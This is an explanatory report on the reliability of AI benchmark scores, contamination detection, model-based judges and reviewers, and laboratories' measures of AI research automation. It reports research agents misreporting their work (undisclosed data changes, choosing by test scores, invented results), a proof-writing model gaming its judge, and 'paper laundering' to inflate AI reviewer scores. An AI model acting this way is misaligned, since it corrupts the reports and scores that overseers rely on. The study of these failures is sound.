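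Astra's scores show how large the effect can be. ARC Prize tested six settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at the lowest setting than without it at the highest. Choosing the best of the six adapter results added at most about three points, far less than the harness did. ARC Prize reports single runs instead of averages, so some of those three points may be due to chance.

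Astra's score of 62.7 percent is the right one to compare with other models' scores, because those models also used the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with that harness. Many reports compared this with Astra's 99.9 percent, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. Other models may also gain a great deal from better software. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with it, against 30.16 percent officially. This is a vendor's own claim, but it is a reason not to treat 99.9 percent as evidence that Astra is better than Opus 5.

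The adapter uses documented features that any customer can call, and they contain no information about the games, so the higher score is not cheating in itself. ARC Prize labels the two results separately because one shows how models compare under equal conditions and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it.

If developers wrote a harness for particular games, the model's score would partly reflect their work. The Decoder reports that in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and zero on an unfamiliar game.

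The Standard harness isn't perfectly fair either. It removes memory that OpenAI trained its models to rely on, which may hurt them more than it hurts some rivals. ARC Prize accepts this because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It now publishes both kinds of result, and it said it was not claiming Astra was a general intelligence.

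OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it, according to The Next Web, which cited *Fortune*'s comparison of archived copies. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The FrontierMath score listed for a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 percent to 78 percent and then to 83 percent.

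Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies explain every revision. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points, which explains the hallucination rate better than a ten-point drop for a rival. But some of the other changes helped Anthropic's models, so the revisions don't show what OpenAI intended.

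### Access to FrontierMath

A developer that can see a benchmark's questions has an advantage even if it never trains on them, because it can, for example, use them to choose between training methods. This possibility led to a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

OpenAI paid for much of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and had access to the questions and solutions for all but a planned hold-out set. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning any of this, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose it. It disclosed the funding only around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its model o3, and disclosed the ownership and data access later.

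Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. The contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open.

OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but outsiders could not check either assurance. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told critics that he believed OpenAI's result. He added, in a comment quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the hold-out set.

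For that set of 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. This prevents a developer from training on Epoch AI's answers, but the developer could still study the questions or pay mathematicians to solve them.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect modest inflation. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems on average, chance alone can move its score on 50 of them by 12 percentage points in either direction. Epoch AI may test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned questions and answers with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors could not study them in the same way.

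### How researchers detect contamination

Training-data contamination occurs when test questions, or material close to them, end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, even in a project that publishes all its data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the test questions from the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in the reinforcement-learning data for the open model Olmo 3 (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since corrected the error.

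Researchers who can't see the training data have to look for indirect signs, for example by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the score falls. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and saw drops of up to 13 percent for some model families.

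Another method is to rewrite the existing questions, for instance by changing names and numbers. A model that has memorised the original answers may fail the new versions, even though they require the same reasoning.

Researchers can also compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends, or compare models whose training data ends at different times. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) combined such a comparison with a test whose source documents, questions and answers had stayed off the public web until the benchmark's formal release.

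Developers usually remove contamination by searching their data for strings of text that also appear in the test. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that pose the same problem in different words, which are harder to catch. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. For each test question, software found the training texts closest in meaning, and a language model judged whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question.

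They found such duplicates for 76 percent of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, including the half with no duplicates in the training data. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the half without duplicates still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not change, though Olmo 3 did little better than guessing on it.

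The experiment reveals a weakness in tests that use fresh questions. If training on copies of some questions also improves answers to new questions of the same type, a model can pass such a test while its score still overstates its general ability. The results don't show that contamination added 10 points to Olmo 3's published scores, because the MuSR duplicates were artificial (the search had found no natural ones) and the gains on MBPP were smaller.

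Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five kinds of contamination and argue that keeping test questions private prevents only the direct leak of those questions. A model may still have read the documents the questions were based on, learned the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or practised the same pattern thousands of times. An agent can also find the answer during the test.

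When a company keeps its training data secret, a clean result from outside tests is weak evidence that its model is uncontaminated. If there is an even chance that a model is contaminated, and a test detects one in five contaminated models with no false alarms, the chance of contamination after a clean result is still 44 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of detection methods, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination.

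Angulo and colleagues want developers to report contamination as "unknown" where they cannot rule it out. None of the 41 evaluation papers and developer documents in their audit addressed all five kinds of contamination. Only 13 percent of the documents stated how much effort, such as attempts and computation, went into getting the best performance from the model. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

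## Can a research agent, or another model, judge its results?

A simple program can compare two tables of numbers, but it cannot determine whether an experiment supports a paper's conclusion. Developers of research agents often leave that judgment to a language model, which may be the agent itself, another copy of the same model or a different model. The model's judgment is quick and inexpensive to obtain, but it is weak evidence.

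A judge tends to miss what the author missed, especially if both are the same model or learned from similar data. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging five judges cuts it only to three fifths, and no number of judges can bring it below half.

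Training can also favour confident reports. If a model's reward depends on how a judge rates its write-up, the model gets as much reward for a false claim of success that the judge believes as for a real success, and less for an honest report of failure. The judge may also see only the experiments the agent chose to write up. Prasad and colleagues found that asking the agent to check its own experiments doesn't avoid these problems.

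### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

The AI Scientist, built by researchers at the company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes machine-learning ideas, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models make judgements at almost every stage. In the system's more open-ended version, an experiment counts as "non-buggy" if the code runs and a model that can read images finds no fault with the plots. An experiment can meet both conditions without testing its intended idea. GPT-4o then helps choose which experiments to develop further.

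The reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads the finished paper alongside the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then scores the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. After producing five independent reviews, the model acts as the conference's area chair, weighing the reviews and making the final decision.

To test the reviewer, Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. They used one set of 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have seen in training, and another set from 2025, after its training data ended. The human baseline came from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS in which two committees independently judged about a tenth of the submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of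 accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing gives about 50 percent.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu et al., preprint, 2026) concludes that the automated reviewer performs on par with people, but acknowledges that the comparison "is not exact" because the two conferences receive different papers.

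The human committee and the automated reviewer also made opposite errors, despite their similar balanced accuracies. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. ICLR had accepted about 35 of every 100 papers in the older set. The automated reviewer would accept 29 of those 35 and 29 of the other 65, so only about half of the papers it accepted would be ones that ICLR had accepted.

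Agreement between human reviewers is also a low standard. *The AI Scientist* (2024), an earlier paper on the system, reports a correlation of only 0.14 between the scores of two human reviewers, and 0.18 between the model's score and the average human score.

Lu and colleagues then used the reviewer to grade The AI Scientist's own papers and found that scores rose with newer underlying models and more computation per paper. They take this as a strong sign that future versions will be much more capable.

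But the test on conference papers does not show that the reviewer can measure this improvement. In papers written by people, clear writing and a convincing layout take effort and may well accompany careful experiments. A language model can write up a failed experiment as fluently as a successful one, so good presentation may not indicate good research in its papers. Newer models also write better, and the score cannot separate that from an improvement in the science.

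Choosing between versions of a system by the reviewer's scores adds to the problem, because it favours whatever the reviewer overrates. This pressure was fairly mild for The AI Scientist, because Lu and colleagues built it from existing models and did not train it on these scores. It is stronger in *AppliedScientist* (2026), where an agent revises a paper several times in response to a model's reviews. That paper calls the reviewer's validity a "prerequisite" for interpreting any gains, and its experiments include scoring by separate reviews that the agent never sees. The agent cannot respond to these hidden reviews directly, but if the same model writes both kinds, the agent still learns what that model rates highly.

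Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions. The human reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold and the other two scored below it. These independent reviews are better evidence than the automated scores, but they cover only three papers, which the team had picked by hand from a larger number.

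### Faults that the finished paper hides

A reviewer who reads only the paper has to trust its account of the experiments. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether that trust is justified for two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering measures, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

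The task was invented so that the models could not know it from their training data. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each row of coloured shapes. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The systems had to develop a program that learned to predict whether the rule would accept a row.

To detect leaks, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A method that didn't use these labels could be expected to score at most 80 or 70 percent, respectively, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used them. Each of the two systems did 20 runs, and neither accessed the test data during training.

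Even so, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97 and 100 percent in four runs. It had used only part of the data provided or generated its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. A near-perfect score in such a paper is a false report of success, because the method was never tested on the benchmark as supplied. The score may be accurate for the data the system used, so a reader who doesn't know about the flipped labels has little reason to doubt it.

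The selection experiment tested how the systems choose between candidate experiments. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidates each. In every project, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data (which developers use to choose between versions) and the test data. The researchers then reversed the test results and left everything else unchanged. A selector that ignored test results, as it should, would have made the same choices as before.

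| Candidate chosen, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. With the test results reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half the time, because that candidate now had the best test score.

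Choosing by test score inflates the winner's score, and the inflation is larger on smaller tests. With 10,000 items, as here, the best of five equally good methods with 70 percent accuracy would score about half a percentage point above its true accuracy. With 500 items, the gap would be about 2.4 points, and more candidates would widen it. The experiment therefore shows that both systems use test results when they choose, but not that their published scores are far too high. The reversed results were also unnatural, and even a person might hesitate to pick a method that did well in validation but badly on the test.

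The other two experiments found poor judgement but little sign that the agents were looking for flattering numbers. When asked to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four listed in 82.4 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when the prompt left out the best previous results. When the prompt included them, the easiest level's share rose from 18.0 to 47.1 percent.

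To test reporting, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered the score on one of them. Neither system consistently chose the more favourable measure. Under one ordering of the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs, even when it gave the worse result. The AI Scientist v2 often reported something other than these two measures.

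These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Agents can also misreport their work in ways other than making undisclosed changes to an experiment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented its results in Thaman's machine-learning task. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common failures.

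### Rewriting papers to please model reviewers

An author can raise a model reviewer's score by rewriting a paper without changing its experiments. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) call this "paper laundering" in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and gave a language model the source text of each and a review written by another model. The model rewrote the paper in a single pass for about 25 cents, and a model reviewer scored the result.

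They tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, for a total of 24 combinations. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Since both rewriting models were GPT models, this fits earlier findings that models prefer text from their own family.

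Most of the edits were stylistic. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

The rewritten papers may deserve higher scores if they are clearer. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can help with readability, but point out that the rewriting model ran no new experiments and worked without human oversight. At most, the gain reflects better writing, and a developer would be wrong to report it as better research. All three reviewers in this test were models, so it doesn't show how much human readers would also have raised the scores.

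In a test on 100 papers, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rewording only the abstract overturned more than half of the AI reviewers' rejections, even when the rewriter did not know which model would review the paper.

Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for people. Some of the agreement between models could reflect real differences in quality, but the weak correlation with human scores makes shared habits a likely cause. This matters for gaming because the same rewrite raised scores from all three models, while a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next.

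Human scores also predicted ICLR's final decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews. Across 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, human scores reached 0.822 and AI scores 0.710 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the decision-makers could read the reviews and may have given less weight to those that seemed machine-written, which weakens the comparison.

### Training a model against a judge of proofs

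A model judge's errors are most likely to be exploited when its scores are used to train another model. The AI company MiniMax trained a model this way on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot check. Its paper *MaxProof* describes a failed attempt and the judge that replaced it.

In the failed attempt, during work on MiniMax's M2 models, one language model graded each proof against a marking scheme. The training scores kept rising. MiniMax later compared them with an independent scorer's and found that the share of proofs scoring at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 from the independent scorer had grown from about 2.9 to 8.0 percent.

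The style of the proofs had changed as well. Their length had nearly tripled, from 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Between 70 and 80 percent now used a template with numbered steps and a section headed "Verification". The share that began "We are given" had risen from 10 to 90 percent. At difficult points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of giving the argument.

MiniMax concluded that the model was not really getting better at mathematics. The false accepts show that the judge became less reliable as training went on, but they do not prove MiniMax's conclusion on their own, since 8.0 percent is a share of all proofs and part of the rise in scores could have been genuine. The judge could have looked accurate on a fixed set of proofs beforehand, but training kept shifting the proofs toward the kinds the judge overrated. The same could happen to an automated paper reviewer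 validated only on past conference submissions.

For its M3 model, MiniMax built a stricter judge with four layers:

1. Simple rules give zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long proofs.
2. A language model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that headings and opening phrases matter less.
3. Three verifiers, which draw on two different models, grade the proof in parallel. Some use a marking scheme, and others look for errors without one.
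4. The lowest of the resulting scores becomes the reward.

Taking the lowest score reduces false accepts but increases false rejections. Suppose each of three verifiers passes 10 percent of wrong proofs and fails 10 percent of correct ones. If their errors are independent, taking the lowest score will accept only one wrong proof in 1,000 but reject about 27 percent of correct ones. MiniMax accepted this tradeoff. A false rejection wastes a good attempt, whereas a false accept teaches the model to write more wrong proofs. If the verifiers tend to miss the same errors, however, far more than one wrong proof in 1,000 will pass.

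*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives some support to MiniMax's choice. Its experiments tracked an exact reward alongside an imperfect verifier's score. When random errors made the verifier too strict, the trained model performed better than its training score indicated.

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that M3 scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, both above the gold-medal threshold. These results do not isolate the effect of the new judge. M3 also had extra training in finding and repairing errors, and for each problem it typically wrote 32 proofs, improved the best over up to ten rounds and then chose one.

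During that search, M3 judges its own proofs. It learned to do so from the rebuilt judge's verdicts, so the search could also miss a type of error that the judge overlooked in training. MiniMax reduces this risk by ending the search early only when at least two proofs have received perfect marks in repeated checks. In some cases, M3 still chose a final proof that was worse than another it had already found.

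Other research on proofs has found similar weaknesses. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved a judge's results on proofs but did not make it more precise at recognising correct final answers. It concludes that current models "often reward stylistic or procedural correctness". *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that the standard ways of using a model as a judge produce verdicts that correlate poorly with expert opinion on university-level proofs.

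### When a model's verdict deserves weight

Defenders of model judges can reply that the realistic alternative is human reviewers, and that models already compare well with them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3 percent of the time, and those of three AI reviewers were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues, and they matched or beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure. GPT-5.2 also beat the top-rated human on the overall quality of its criticisms.

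Baumann and colleagues themselves cite a survey from the AAAI 2026 conference whose participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including how well the reviews identified technical errors.

These results are compatible with the failures above, because finding a fault is a different task from certifying that there is none. If a model reports that some test rows also appear in the training data, someone can look up the rows, but a verdict that a paper is sound gives them nothing specific to check. Also, presumably nobody had repeatedly revised the papers in the study of 45 scientists to get a favorable review from a model.

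A judge also does better with more evidence. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for their four faults in projects from the two research systems, half of which contained the fault it was looking for. Given only a project's paper, the model was right 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time. For leaked test data, accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 percent. The researchers had planted some of the faults, including the leaks, and natural ones could be harder to spot.

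A clean verdict is much stronger evidence that a project is sound when the judge has the logs and code. Suppose one in five projects contains a fault. With the error rates from this test, a clean verdict based on the paper alone lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 to 19 percent, while one based on the logs and code lowers it to 7 percent. The judge with the logs and code still wrongly flagged 30 percent of sound projects, so a person would have to check the faults it reports.

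A marking scheme or reference answer should help for the same reason, since it gives the judge something definite to compare the work with. But it does not make the judge safe to train against, because the judge in MiniMax's failed attempt had a marking scheme.

A model's verdict therefore deserves the most weight when the question is narrow, the agent could not edit the evidence, and nobody has selected or trained the agent on that judge's scores. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the soundness of a learned verifier as "empirical rather than guaranteed". An error rate measured on one agent's work may not hold for the next agent, particularly if the developer used the judge to improve that next agent.

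## How much do laboratories' own measures of AI research progress show?

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones and publish figures on how much of that work the models do. Outsiders can rarely see the tasks, logs or code behind these figures. How much a figure shows depends on what the company counted, who or what did the rating, and which parts someone else could repeat.

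### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index rates research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of a task under close human direction, and more than 90 percent of the work was at that level or above. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

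Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges difficulties including the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders can read the definitions of the levels but can't see the tasks, so they can't check whether the models rated them correctly. The comparison with February is also valid only if the ratings used the same standard both times.

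The share would be hard to interpret even with a perfect rater, because it counts only work above a threshold. In August, roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3, one level below "leads". A modest improvement in the model could move much of that work up to "leads", and the share would then rise far more than research output. This could partly explain the jump from 1 to 26 percent.

### Code written and code made faster

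In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. This count needs less judgement than a rating, and an auditor with access to the company's records could repeat it. But it measures the volume of code, which tends to grow when code becomes easier to produce. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80 percent even though the engineers have handed over none of their old work.

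More code also has to pass through the rest of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck, which Anthropic calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. If a fraction $p$ of a project's time goes to one activity, and that activity becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

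Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time. Making the coding ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of about 1.8, and making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed.

A third measure, closer to a laboratory experiment, is a test Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In the company's description, which the blogger skybrian reproduces, Anthropic fixes the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*.

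This result is easier to audit than the 26 percent figure. Anyone with the starting code, the finished code, the checks and a similar machine could time both versions without trusting Claude's opinion or agreeing on what "leading" means. They could also search the new code for hacks like those agents used on GSO, such as deleted features.

Even a speed-up that passes this inspection is limited evidence of progress in AI research. Its size depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so a 52-fold speed-up on this script does not imply the same gain on code that engineers have already tuned for large training runs. The human figure of 4 times is for one working day, and a person with a month might achieve much more. Most importantly, Anthropic chose the goal and the measure of success, so the test does not cover deciding which problem to work on and what result would settle it, which researchers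 also have to do.

Anthropic separately tests research judgement by showing a model the record of a working session up to the point where a researcher made a mistake, then asking for the next step. BeInCrypto reports that Mythos Preview picked a better step than the researcher 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5. The choice of sessions favours the model because each contains a human mistake. A model could beat the researcher on most of these and still choose worse in ordinary sessions.

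### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement doesn't say what results would have met or missed the goal.

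Much of the published evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices customers pay. The research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for each eight-hour day of human work. Both figures measure input, so a day in which an agent fails repeatedly counts the same as a productive one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

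The more direct evidence is how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI had an AI classifier sort the sessions by outcome and by how long the task would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, though it allows for human direction.

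OpenAI left sessions with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 30 were unclear, the published rate would be 71 percent, while the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may have learned which ones agents do well. That would raise the success rate even if the model had not improved.

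OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects overall research progress to lag behind them. It also reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what the agents produce, and that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Two research questions, graded by experts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the parts of research that these measures mostly leave out. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who wrote the original paper to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

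The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data that differ from its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each paper's question, with $3,000 of API credits for its own reasoning, further credits for experiments, a virtual machine and access to the open web.

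Both agents' papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 (reject) and the tabular paper a 1 (strong reject). Viet Nguyen, who graded the tabular paper, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal inside the model could work because the few it had tried did not.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

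From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. When AI reviewers attacked the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims.
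3. They did not go back and start again. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.
4. They had little sense of their resources. Both spent less than half of their API budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours before a deadline although its own reviewer had just rejected the paper.
5. They lost track of instructions, including rules on how long to explore. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

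Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same problems. This agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the Claude agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. But it found and used a dataset with a real shift, while the Claude agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts.

Benchmark gaming doesn't explain these failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the logs or code, and the agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent caught every case.

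Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own approach. The paper discloses that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team has released the expert reviews and most of the underlying material, so others can judge whether the agents' papers deserved better reviews. The team could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

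The findings are compatible with OpenAI's claim about an intern, since an intern works on well-defined tasks under direction. But they are evidence against taking that claim, or the 26 percent, as a sign that agents could soon run whole projects. Kirgis and colleagues concede that this may matter less than it seems, because well-specified engineering alone could greatly speed up AI development.

### Felt speed and measured speed

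Laboratories also ask their staff how much AI helps them, but a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives good reason to be wary of the answers. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster, so they misjudged even the direction of the effect. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and is not a current estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers newer data on how AI accelerates software developers.

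In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey to discuss automated research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, so weak measures can understate progress as well as overstate it.

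### An outside audit of Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

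METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its earlier rate. Anthropic had already published a lower figure in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the figures differ because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

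| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

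The spread shows how much the results depend on choices that a single headline figure doesn't reveal. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warns the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or language model can grade. A doubling on such tasks would be consistent with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

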